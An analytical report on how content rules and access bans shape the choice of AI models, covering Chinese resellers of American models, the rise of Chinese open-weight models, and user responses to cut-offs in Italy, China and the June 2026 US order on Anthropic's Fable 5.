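People in China have taken up AI despite content rules. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, estimates that more than 700 million people, over half the population, used generative AI by mid-2026 (Wang, 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*). The figure was 602 million in December 2025 (Xinhua, 2026, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*). These totals cover every kind of generative AI and don't show which models people use.

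According to CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), which summarizes the same CNNIC report, 76.0% of users ask AI questions, 47.8% use it for images or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work documents such as meeting minutes and slides. The questions could be about anything from recipes to politics, but the other uses rarely run into the content rules.

In an earlier CNNIC survey that asked directly about domestic models, more than 90% of users named them as their first choice, China Daily (2025) reported when the total number of users was 515 million. It is hard to tell from this whether people want to leave domestic models, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in mainland China, so the answers partly reflect what is available. Users who prefer domestic models may also use foreign ones. For example, a developer who writes code with Claude might use Doubao for everything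 else.

People may also hesitate to tell a state body that they use a service the firewall blocks. Chen and Yang found little sign of such caution among the students they surveyed. When asked directly, 68.9% admitted distrusting the central government, compared with 69.7% under a method that hid individual answers. But Chen and Yang had promised the students that they were independent of the government, which CNNIC could not do.

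### The resale market for American models

People in China who want an American model often buy access from a reseller. Zilan Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". Each one takes payment in yuan and runs a server outside China that passes customers' requests to a company such as Anthropic as if they were the reseller's own. Legitimate gateways such as OpenRouter work in a similar way but have agreements with the model companies.

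The customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, as well as companies that use the models internally or build them into products. They usually pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little because they split flat-rate subscriptions among many customers, use promotional credit and, in some cases, pay with stolen cards. Some resellers may also sell records of customers' conversations to companies that train models, though Qian could not verify how common this is.

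Unauthorised access to restricted models is cheaper than authorised access would be, so the main deterrent is risk. Using a VPN to get past the firewall, by contrast, usually costs extra, and that cost is much of what deters people.

One risk is getting the wrong model. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, whose work Qian cites, audited 17 of these services and found widespread substitution. The resellers' version of Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one. The substitute can be a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen, so a customer who pays for an American model may get answers from one trained to meet Chinese content rules.

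The trade is large, although nobody knows how many people use it. The security firm Team Cymru first confirmed 10,867 relay servers and later raised its count to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). Over eight days, it saw just over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to 304 relays in one cluster, or about 13 addresses per relay. If all 80,000 relays had that ratio, they would serve about a million addresses, equal to 0.15% of China's generative AI users. This estimate is very rough, because a whole office can share one address. Even with ten people behind each address, the share would be only about 1.5%.

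### The Ministry of State Security's warning

On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's intelligence and secret police agency, warned the public about these resellers. Its notice, *“AI中转站”风险不容小觑 国家安全部发布提示* (2026), lists four dangers. Resellers may keep or sell their customers' data, pass off cheap models as expensive ones, plant malicious code, or send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires. The ministry did not mention the political content of foreign models' answers.

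It was also fairly frank about why people use the services, listing low prices, easy payment, access to many models in one place, and a way around limits on foreign models. It acknowledged that resellers fill a gap in the market. It advised users to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive details from what they send, but did not tell them to stop using American models.

An AI service that hasn't registered with the authorities is illegal in China, but most small resellers escape punishment, which fits Qian's view that Beijing is not especially motivated to cut its developers off. Most obstacles come from the American side, where Anthropic in particular has added identity checks.

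Beijing's attitude may be hardening. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted the notice as a sign that officials were extending their scrutiny from developers to intermediaries. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September the minister, Chen Yixin, put threats to political and ideological security first in a list of six AI risks. But Chen was warning about hostile groups that use AI to mass-produce political rumours, not about individual users who ask Claude about 1989.

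### Coding or censorship?

Customers of these resellers get around two sets of restrictions. China blocks foreign sites and requires public chatbots to register, while OpenAI and Anthropic turn away customers in China. If Beijing dropped its content rules, a developer in Shanghai still couldn't buy Claude from Anthropic. The size of the resale market therefore can't show how many people the content rules drive away from Chinese models.

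Research and reporting on the buyers suggest that they mainly want the models for coding. According to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, Chinese developers still look for American models because those models write better code. The individual developers Qian describes use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write software.

Claude is very popular with Chinese developers even though Anthropic has the strictest blocks. This suggests that they want more than frank answers about Chinese politics, which they could get from almost any American model. Resellers can also read and keep everything their customers type, which makes them a poor place to ask forbidden questions. I give this second point less weight, because logging didn't deter the students in Chen and Yang's study.

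Some of the demand comes from Chinese AI companies. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of collecting answers from American models on a huge scale to train their own, partly through transfer stations. Companies that do this want the models' abilities, so their demand has little to do with the content rules.

Some customers who pay resellers a tenth of the official rate would probably not pay the full rate if Anthropic opened for business in China. The size of the resale market therefore overstates even the demand that the American restrictions hold back.

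The gaps in the evidence on motive all make political use harder to detect. Qian's profiles of buyers come from informal conversations, in which people have good reason not to mention forbidden questions. Team Cymru could not read the prompts that passed through the relays. People who want to talk politics with a foreign chatbot may also reach it directly through a VPN, in which case counts of resellers miss them.

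Comparing the mainland with Hong Kong would help separate the effect of China's chatbot rules from that of American companies' access bans. OpenAI and Anthropic bar users in both places, but the mainland's rules for public chatbots don't apply in Hong Kong. If mainlanders sought out American models much more than Hong Kongers with similar jobs and incomes, the Chinese restrictions would be a plausible reason. Team Cymru's published figures can't be used for this comparison because they combine addresses from both places.

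People who buy access to a model for coding also get one that will discuss Liu Xiaobo. The Instagram study suggests that some of them will eventually ask about censored topics. Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that few will do so regularly unless someone encourages them.

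## Why Chinese open-weight models have spread worldwide

Developers outside China have been moving to Chinese models, while developers in China pay resellers for American ones. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, and the companies that make them must satisfy China's content rules at home. Use of these models abroad has grown enormously since early 2025, which suggests that such rules don't drive users away in large numbers.

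How widely Chinese models have spread depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. In November 2026 they handled more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, yet a survey from the same month implies that they received less than 4% of what American companies spend on models. Both figures can be right because a small number of customers run huge volumes of cheap tokens.

### Downloads

The longest record comes from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place to share open-weight models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues analysed its weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. In the last year of that period, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and models from American developers for 15.8%.

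The study counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. It ignores models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. It includes image and speech models as well as language models. More than half of the year's downloads came from individuals or international online groups, many of whom compress or adapt models that companies made. A Qwen model that a volunteer has compressed to fit on a laptop may therefore not count as Chinese.

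In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. The two figures may use different filters, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how fast the share grew.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from well-known developers. By March 2025, Chinese models had 97 million total downloads and American models had 177 million. Chinese models took the lead that summer, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Over those twelve months, Chinese models accounted for about 62% of new downloads of Chinese, American and European models.

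This count includes every request for a model's files, so a test program that fetches the same small model all day can add many downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Lambert and Brand attribute its lead mainly to its smallest models, which run on an ordinary computer.

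Some large American models did better than some of their Chinese counterparts when Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both open-weight, reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell short of theirs.

Chinese models also have a large lead in adaptation, which takes more commitment than downloading. They were the basis for 10% of new adapted models on Hugging Face in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

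### Tokens on OpenRouter

News reports in July 2026 gave Chinese models' share among American companies on OpenRouter as 46%, 58%, 60% and 63%, which has caused some confusion.

| Period | Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Average over the year before the 2026 surge | 11% |
| Weekly, from 8 February 2026 to about the end of June | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% |
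| First week of July 2026 | 63% |
| Mid-July 2026 | About 58% |

The first three rows come from a CNBC investigation that Quartz summarised. The July figures come from 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart on a Chinese financial news site. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes the 60% figure to Bloomberg, which probably rounded it.

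Timing is the simplest explanation for the different figures, since CNBC published on 7 July and its data probably ended before the July spike. But for that to be true, the share must have jumped to 17 points above its previous peak in about a week. The reports may also have counted tokens or identified American companies differently.

These figures are easy to confuse with the share for the whole platform, which has customers worldwide. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026) gives both the 46% peak for American companies and a figure of 46.4% for all customers. Lambert and Brand's 72.7% for January 2026 covers only the ten most-used open models, so its total excludes the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

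Six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the platform's total of 210 trillion. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. The ranking does not break down the remaining 80 trillion tokens by country, so the overall ratio of Chinese to American use cannot be calculated from it.

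The Chinese share was about the same in October. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 87 trillion of 172 trillion tokens, or 50%, in the week of 5 to 11 October.

American models' traffic on OpenRouter grew even as their share fell. The whole platform handled only 7.18 trillion tokens in the same week of November 2025, and the three American models in the 2026 top nine handled more than twice that. Most of the Chinese growth must have been new use, because there was far too little traffic in 2025 for existing customers switching to account for it.

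Besides consumer apps, OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own machines or buy access to directly from a developer or cloud company. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on the data, partly because they overrepresent models that developers can't easily get elsewhere. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, has said that American companies use Chinese models disproportionately for agents, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. An agent works through a job in many steps and may reread the same files at each one, so it uses far more tokens than a person asking questions.

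### Spending and firms

Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs a gateway for businesses and publishes shares of tokens and spending in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
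| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

Vercel calls this an open-weight series, but it counts only four companies that serve their own models, all of them Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the token share kept rising after July and reached a record 62% on 22 August, although the average over the previous two months was about half.

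The June shares imply that a token from these four companies cost about a tenth as much as a token from anyone else. By July the ratio had risen to about a sixth, because customers had started to buy more expensive Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and account for nearly all of the increase in spending. Even so, Anthropic received 65% of the money in July for 30% of the tokens.

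OpenRouter's customers also spend heavily on American models. In November, they spent the most on software implementation, where Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies. These companies put 4% of their model spending into open models, and 89% of that went to Chinese companies, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Chinese open models therefore received about 3.6% of model spending (0.04 × 0.89). This share understates their use because a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own chips pays the developer nothing.

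The share of firms is small too. Among American businesses that buy AI, the share paying for a platform that serves many models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June, by Ramp's measure. Fortune (2026) reported 6.1% for July, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported 6.4% for August, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. The share that uses open-weight models is probably lower, since these platforms also sell closed models.

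The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 42.4% in June to 43.8% in August, and OpenAI's share barely changed. If many firms were leaving American suppliers for Chinese ones, both shares should have fallen.

### How a few firms can dominate the token count

Ramp's June figures show how 5.8% of firms could produce such large token shares. Suppose that 1,000 firms of equal size buy AI. Fifty-eight of them use multi-model platforms and spend Ramp's median for such firms, $248 per employee, while the other 942 spend the overall median of $10.59. For each employee per firm, that comes to

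- 58 × $248 = $14,384 from the heavy users
- 942 × $10.59 = $9,976 from everyone else

5.8% of the firms do 59% of the spending. If these heavy users put a tenth of their budget, $1,438, into Chinese models that cost a tenth as much per token as American ones, that money buys as many tokens as $14,384 would buy from an American company. The remaining $22,921 of all the firms' spending still goes to American models.

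Chinese share of tokens = 14,384 / (14,384 + 22,921) = 39%

Chinese models would have 39% of the tokens but only 5.9% of the spending, close to Vercel's figures for July. If only the 58 heavy users bought through a gateway, the gateway would record a Chinese share of 53%. Yet no firm in this example has stopped buying American models, and 94% have never used a Chinese one.

The assumption that heavy users spend a tenth of their budget on Chinese models is invented, and real firms differ in size. The medians also leave out the biggest spenders. Ramp found that the top 1% of firms spent $7,205 per employee in August, so token use may be even more concentrated than in the example.

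### Price per token and cost per job

According to Park, a million input tokens cost $0.14 from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5.00 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. But V4 Flash is DeepSeek's cheapest model, so this gap is a poor measure of what a customer pays for equal quality. In a closer match reported by Quartz, GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of agents, at about a fifth of the price.

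Customers ultimately pay for finished jobs, and models can use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job:

cost per job = price per token × tokens per job

A model that charges a fifth of the price per token saves 40%, not 80%, if it needs three times as many tokens for the same task. Token use matters more as customers give Chinese models longer tasks. On Vercel's gateway, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as the older K2.5, mostly because customers gave it bigger jobs.

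Some companies have reported how much they saved by switching. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic had cost more than the company's entire payroll and that DeepSeek cost a tenth as much. 凤凰网 reports a saving of about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower replies.

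Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made Chinese models the default for its engineers. Its AI spending fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing. Companies choose to publicise successes like this one, and a firm that tried a Chinese model and switched back has less reason to announce it.

If price causes much of the shift to Chinese models, cheaper American models should slow it. American companies evidently think lower prices might help. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

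According to Ramp, the average price that businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in late summer. Ramp attributes the drop to price cuts and cheaper American models, and hardly at all to Chinese ones. But Chinese models still led on OpenRouter in November, so the cuts had not reversed the trend toward them among OpenRouter's customers.

Customers seem less likely to leave a supplier that offers cheap models of its own. OpenAI customers who want to save money can choose a cheaper OpenAI model, and many do. The cheapest GPT-5 model accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway in July. Anthropic's cheapest model cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price, so customers who wanted a very cheap model, such as Lindy, had to go elsewhere.

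### Good enough, and then better

Price alone can't explain why use of open-weight models rose sharply in 2026. These models were already far cheaper in late 2025, yet Demirer and colleagues found that the models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell then.

The low prices of Chinese models probably mattered more as the models improved. In July 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones, according to Quartz. Michigan Public reported a gap of six to twelve months. A gap of that size matters very little for tasks that models could already do a year ago, though it matters a great deal for the hardest work.

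Most corporate work is relatively easy, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Companies can send routine coding, summaries and customer service to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for difficult problems. One user told Fortune (2026) in July that Chinese models were "pretty close on code and research". He found that good enough at a few cents per million output tokens, compared with $30 to $50 for an American model.

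Kimi K3 is a useful case because Moonshot released it on 16 July, after the United States had lifted its June order on Anthropic's models. Total Kimi use on Vercel's gateway more than quadrupled that month. Use of older Kimi models fell only slightly, so very little of K3's use replaced theirs. The Kimi app had about 930,000 downloads worldwide in the week after the release, three times as many as the week before. Such a jump at the launch of a better model is expected if the models' own merits attract users.

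Users who want an open-weight model can't choose the best American models, because those are closed. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, the leading Chinese open model overtook the leading American one in December 2024. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones about seven months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, since people who download models tend to pick the best one available.

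Chinese companies also release more open-weight models. Baidu published no models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so a developer that rarely publishes quickly loses its users. In Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 and none a year later.

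### The freedom to change a model

Business buyers also say they want control over their models and data. Fortune reported in August that they like being able to train an open-weight model further for their own work, and that they want assurance that nobody will use their data to train a competing product.

Many developers alter these models. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models built from Qwen, more than from Google's and Meta's models combined. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

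Openness is a weaker explanation for the gateway figures. Vercel's shares count only tokens that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai serve themselves. A customer who uses DeepSeek's own service can't alter the weights and has to send the data to DeepSeek, much as with a closed model. These customers may value being able to move to another host later, but their main benefit now is a low price.

The advantage of Chinese open-weight models over American ones lies more in their quality, range of sizes and frequent releases than in the freedom to alter them. Anyone can download and retrain American open-weight models such as GPT-OSS and Nemotron too, so that freedom can't explain why people choose a Chinese one.

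### Governments that want independence

Open-weight models also appeal to governments that want "sovereign AI", because a government can train such a model on local data and keep it on computers in its own country. Hugging Face lists national projects with this aim in South Korea and Switzerland. But both countries are developing their own models, so a wish for independence doesn't automatically benefit China.

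In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. SEA-LION is meant to handle Southeast Asian languages better than general models do, and the programme had built some earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

Singapore probably chose Qwen over other open-weight models more for how well it handled the region's languages than out of fear of losing access to American technology. That fear would explain why Singapore wanted open weights, but it could have kept its copies of Llama and Gemma just as easily. A country that builds on Qwen is also not fully independent, because it must rely on Alibaba for the next version or find another base model.

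### The missing complaint about censorship

Buyers who have publicly explained why they chose Chinese models mainly cite cost, adequate quality and control. According to Quartz, they worry mostly about data security and the developers' ties to Beijing. A company can avoid sending data to China by running the model itself or using a host outside the country. Buyers rarely mention censorship in these accounts, either as a reason to avoid Chinese models or as a drawback they considered and accepted.

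Chinese developers are subject to strict content rules, but they also publish their weights and charge low prices, and the growth figures can't show how much each of these affected adoption. The growth therefore doesn't show that users are indifferent to censorship. The models might have spread even faster without the rules. People who care most about political answers may also have stayed with American models, in which case they would not be among the new users.

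American open-weight models provide a partial check on whether censorship puts users off, since they are also free to download but don't have to pass the Chinese test. If it put many users off, the American models should have an advantage over Chinese ones of similar quality and price. The strong downloads of GPT-OSS and Nemotron are consistent with that, but they could also reflect a preference for American suppliers or good engineering. On OpenRouter in November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was in the top nine, while Chinese models held the first four places, so any advantage the American models had was too small to outweigh the other differences.

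Coding rarely triggers the content rules, so the b × restriction term in the choice model is probably close to zero for much of this use. The growth of Chinese models is therefore good evidence that content rules don't deter coders, but weak evidence about whether they deter people who want news or history.

Chinese models have also started to reach the general public through personal assistants. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's share of the tokens for these assistants more than tripled in July, mostly by taking share from Google. The public's questions are more likely to touch on politics, but the company that builds an assistant chooses its model, usually with price in mind, and users may never learn which model it is.

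## What happened when access to American models was cut off

Most customers who adopted Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 had not lost access to anything, so the growth of those models can't show how people respond to losing a model. Access cut-offs test this more directly because they happen on a known date and remove the model completely. If a cut-off ends, researchers can also see whether users return.

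Only a few cut-offs have happened, and each is hard to draw conclusions from. Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had almost no other chatbot to switch to. The American companies that shut out China had never officially sold there. The American order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and a strong Chinese rival went on sale partway through.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models, and lifted the block in late April after the company responded. The motive was privacy, so this was not a political restriction in the usual sense, but users lost the service just as abruptly.

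Many Italians looked for a way around the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate how often people in Italy would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. Actual searches were 52.2 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 20.6 points above it over the working week. These are points on an index that Google scales to the total number of searches, so they don't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

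The two economists also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where a person is connecting from. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to detect, rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. They had no daily figures for VPN use. The searches died down over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a VPN or lost interest.

The effect on work is less clear. Kreitmeir and Raschky first studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50% less likely to release finished software in the first two working days of the block, and then recovered.

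That result did not hold up in the larger paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky. They compared the output of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely than before to produce something on the first two working days after the block, possibly because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

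*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for nearly four months and found the opposite for beginners. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the block, and the newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less. The longer period can't fully explain the disagreement, because output had already fallen by about 8% in the first week. The choice of measure may also matter, since Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did in a week.

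Bonabi and colleagues also came closest to measuring switching. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, was still available in Italy. If many people had replaced ChatGPT with Copilot, the block should have reduced output less in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects that used only other languages, a difference well within the margin of error. Copilot is a closed American product that relied on OpenAI's technology, so a move to it would not have counted as displacement.

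Italians had almost no foreign chatbot to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible during the block, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. If those dates are right, Italian users could only evade the block or do without, so the displacement rate was close to zero however much they minded the block. The case is good evidence that people try to evade a sudden block, but we can't use it to predict what they would do now that they have dozens of models to choose from.

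### American companies shut out China

OpenAI had never officially supported China, but many developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024, the company announced that it would block this traffic starting 9 July. Within days, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) offered free tokens and help moving software to their own models.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from China or another country it doesn't serve. Zhipu again offered to take over the customers.

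Offers like these make displacement more likely because, in the choice model, free tokens lower the rival's price and help with moving lowers the switching cost, just when the customer's usual option disappears. The offers show that rivals hoped to win customers, but they don't show how many customers accepted.

Chinese developers could also keep using American models. In 2024, Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its own cloud. The resale trade described earlier, with its tens of thousands of relay servers, was still large in 2026. Many people still paid for unauthorised access after two years of free offers and large improvements in Chinese models, which suggests that the cut-offs moved only some users off American models.

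Anthropic's ownership rule would be a better test than OpenAI's withdrawal. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can lose access to Claude even though it is outside both the Great Firewall and China's chatbot rules. If such firms moved to Chinese models faster than other firms in Singapore, the cut-off would be a likely cause, although their Chinese parent companies might prefer Chinese suppliers anyway.

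### Countries without American services

A third kind of evidence comes from countries that American companies don't serve. Estimates Microsoft published in January 2026 put DeepSeek's share of AI use at about 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and 25% in Iran. OpenAI served none of the five. In several African countries, where ChatGPT is mostly available, DeepSeek's share was between about 10% and 20%.

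If Russians would otherwise have used DeepSeek as much as people in those African countries do, the lack of American services would account for 23 to 33 percentage points of its share in Russia. The same calculation for Iran gives only 5 to 15 points. The gap between these estimates suggests that other differences between the countries matter a great deal.

Factors other than blocked access could help explain DeepSeek's share in these countries. Sanctions make it hard for Russians, Cubans and Iranians to pay any American company, while DeepSeek's chatbot is free. Russia has its own chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and China has many. People in countries on good terms with Beijing may trust a Chinese product more, and their governments may encourage its use. The estimates may also miss people who reach ChatGPT through a VPN, because their traffic appears to come from another country. That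 would make DeepSeek's share look larger than it is, especially where people have the most reason to use a VPN.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The American order of June 2026 is the best-documented case. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Screening every customer would have been complicated, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

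The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the bypass allowed. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic, which Trump had already barred from federal agencies.

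The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers had gone eighteen full days without the models. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that, in the meantime, OpenAI had accepted that each customer for GPT-5.6, then its latest model, would need government approval. For a short time, political restrictions covered the newest models from both leading American suppliers.

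The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. The best way to measure the order's effect would have been to compare foreigners who lost the model with Americans who kept it. Without that comparison group, researchers can only compare the months before and after the order.

### Before and after on one gateway

Vercel's monthly reports on its gateway for businesses cover the whole period. The April and May figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

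| Share of Vercel's gateway in 2026 | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, share of tokens | Under 1% | 17% | 22.6% | About 25% |
| Anthropic, share of tokens | 26% | 32% | 32% | 30% |
| Anthropic, share of spending | 61% | 65% | 61% | 65% |

DeepSeek's big jump in traffic came in May, before the order. Vercel attributes it to the launch of DeepSeek V4, whose cheaper version cost 20 to 50 times less than comparable Anthropic models. Vercel also says that price alone could not have moved so much traffic in a month, so customers who tested V4 must have found it good enough for real products.

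The shares do not account for growth in the gateway's total tokens, which rose by 20% in May, 29% in June and 59% in July. If May's total is set at 100, DeepSeek handled less than 1 in April, 17 in May, 29 in June and about 51 in July. Its smallest gain, about 12, came in June, the month of the cut-off, compared with about 16 in May and 22 in July.

Daily figures would be more informative, since any push toward open-weight models should appear as a jump in their share in the days after 12 June. Constellation Research gives a figure for one day, 24 June, when open-weight models had 28.4% of the gateway's tokens, slightly less than their 29% average for the month. That figure shows no sign of a jump, though a single day proves little.

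Fable 5 was also too new for its removal to free up much traffic. In its first four days, it received 22 requests for every 100 that customers sent to Anthropic's previous top model, Opus 4.8, according to Vercel. That makes 18% of the two models' combined requests (22/122). Suppose these two models had handled all of Anthropic's traffic, which was 32% of the gateway's tokens, and that their requests were equally long. Fable 5 would then have had about 6% of all tokens:

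0.18 × 32% ≈ 5.8%

The true figure was probably lower because customers also used other Claude models, although longer requests to Fable 5 would raise it. DeepSeek gained 5.6 percentage points in June. The order could explain that whole gain only if nearly every Fable 5 request had gone to DeepSeek. That is unlikely, because these customers had just chosen Anthropic's most expensive model and Opus 4.8 was still on sale, while DeepSeek was one of the cheapest suppliers on the gateway.

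### Where Anthropic's customers spent their money

Customers spent about 19% more on Anthropic's models through the gateway in June than in May. Total spending on the gateway grew faster, by 27%, so Anthropic's share fell four points to 61%. Its share was also 61% in April, so the fall may reflect an unusually high share in May rather than damage from the order.

Anthropic's lost share seems to have gone mostly to OpenAI, whose share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, an increase equal to about 70% of Anthropic's decline. The four Chinese open-weight companies that Vercel tracks stayed just under 4%, as they had since April. This is consistent with Lisk's study of OpenRouter, which found that users of one closed model mostly substitute another closed model.

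However, a move to a cheaper model can be hard to see in spending figures. At the prices given earlier, if a customer moved $1,000 of work from Fable 5 to DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Anthropic would lose $1,000 but DeepSeek would gain only about $70. Some of Anthropic's customers could therefore have gone to Chinese models without visibly changing the Chinese share of spending.

The July figures give a better idea of what Fable 5's users did while it was unavailable. After Fable 5 returned, it received 13.2% of all spending on the gateway, according to Vercel, but Anthropic's total share rose by only about four points. The share of Anthropic's other models must therefore have fallen from about 61% to 52%. Most of the money spent on Fable 5 seems to have come from customers who would otherwise have bought another Claude model. If so, most Fable 5 users probably went back to those models when it disappeared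 in June.

A good older model from the same supplier seems to have kept most users from leaving, as in the invented example in the first section. The June order is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government cut off everything a company sells.

Ramp's records of American businesses show no damage to Anthropic either. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points, to 39.5%. Anthropic's share rose again in July, to 43.5%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

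This measure would miss many of the people most likely to leave, because it covers only American businesses and the order was aimed at foreigners. It also counts a firm as a customer if it pays Anthropic any amount, so a firm could move half its work to a Chinese model without lowering the figure.

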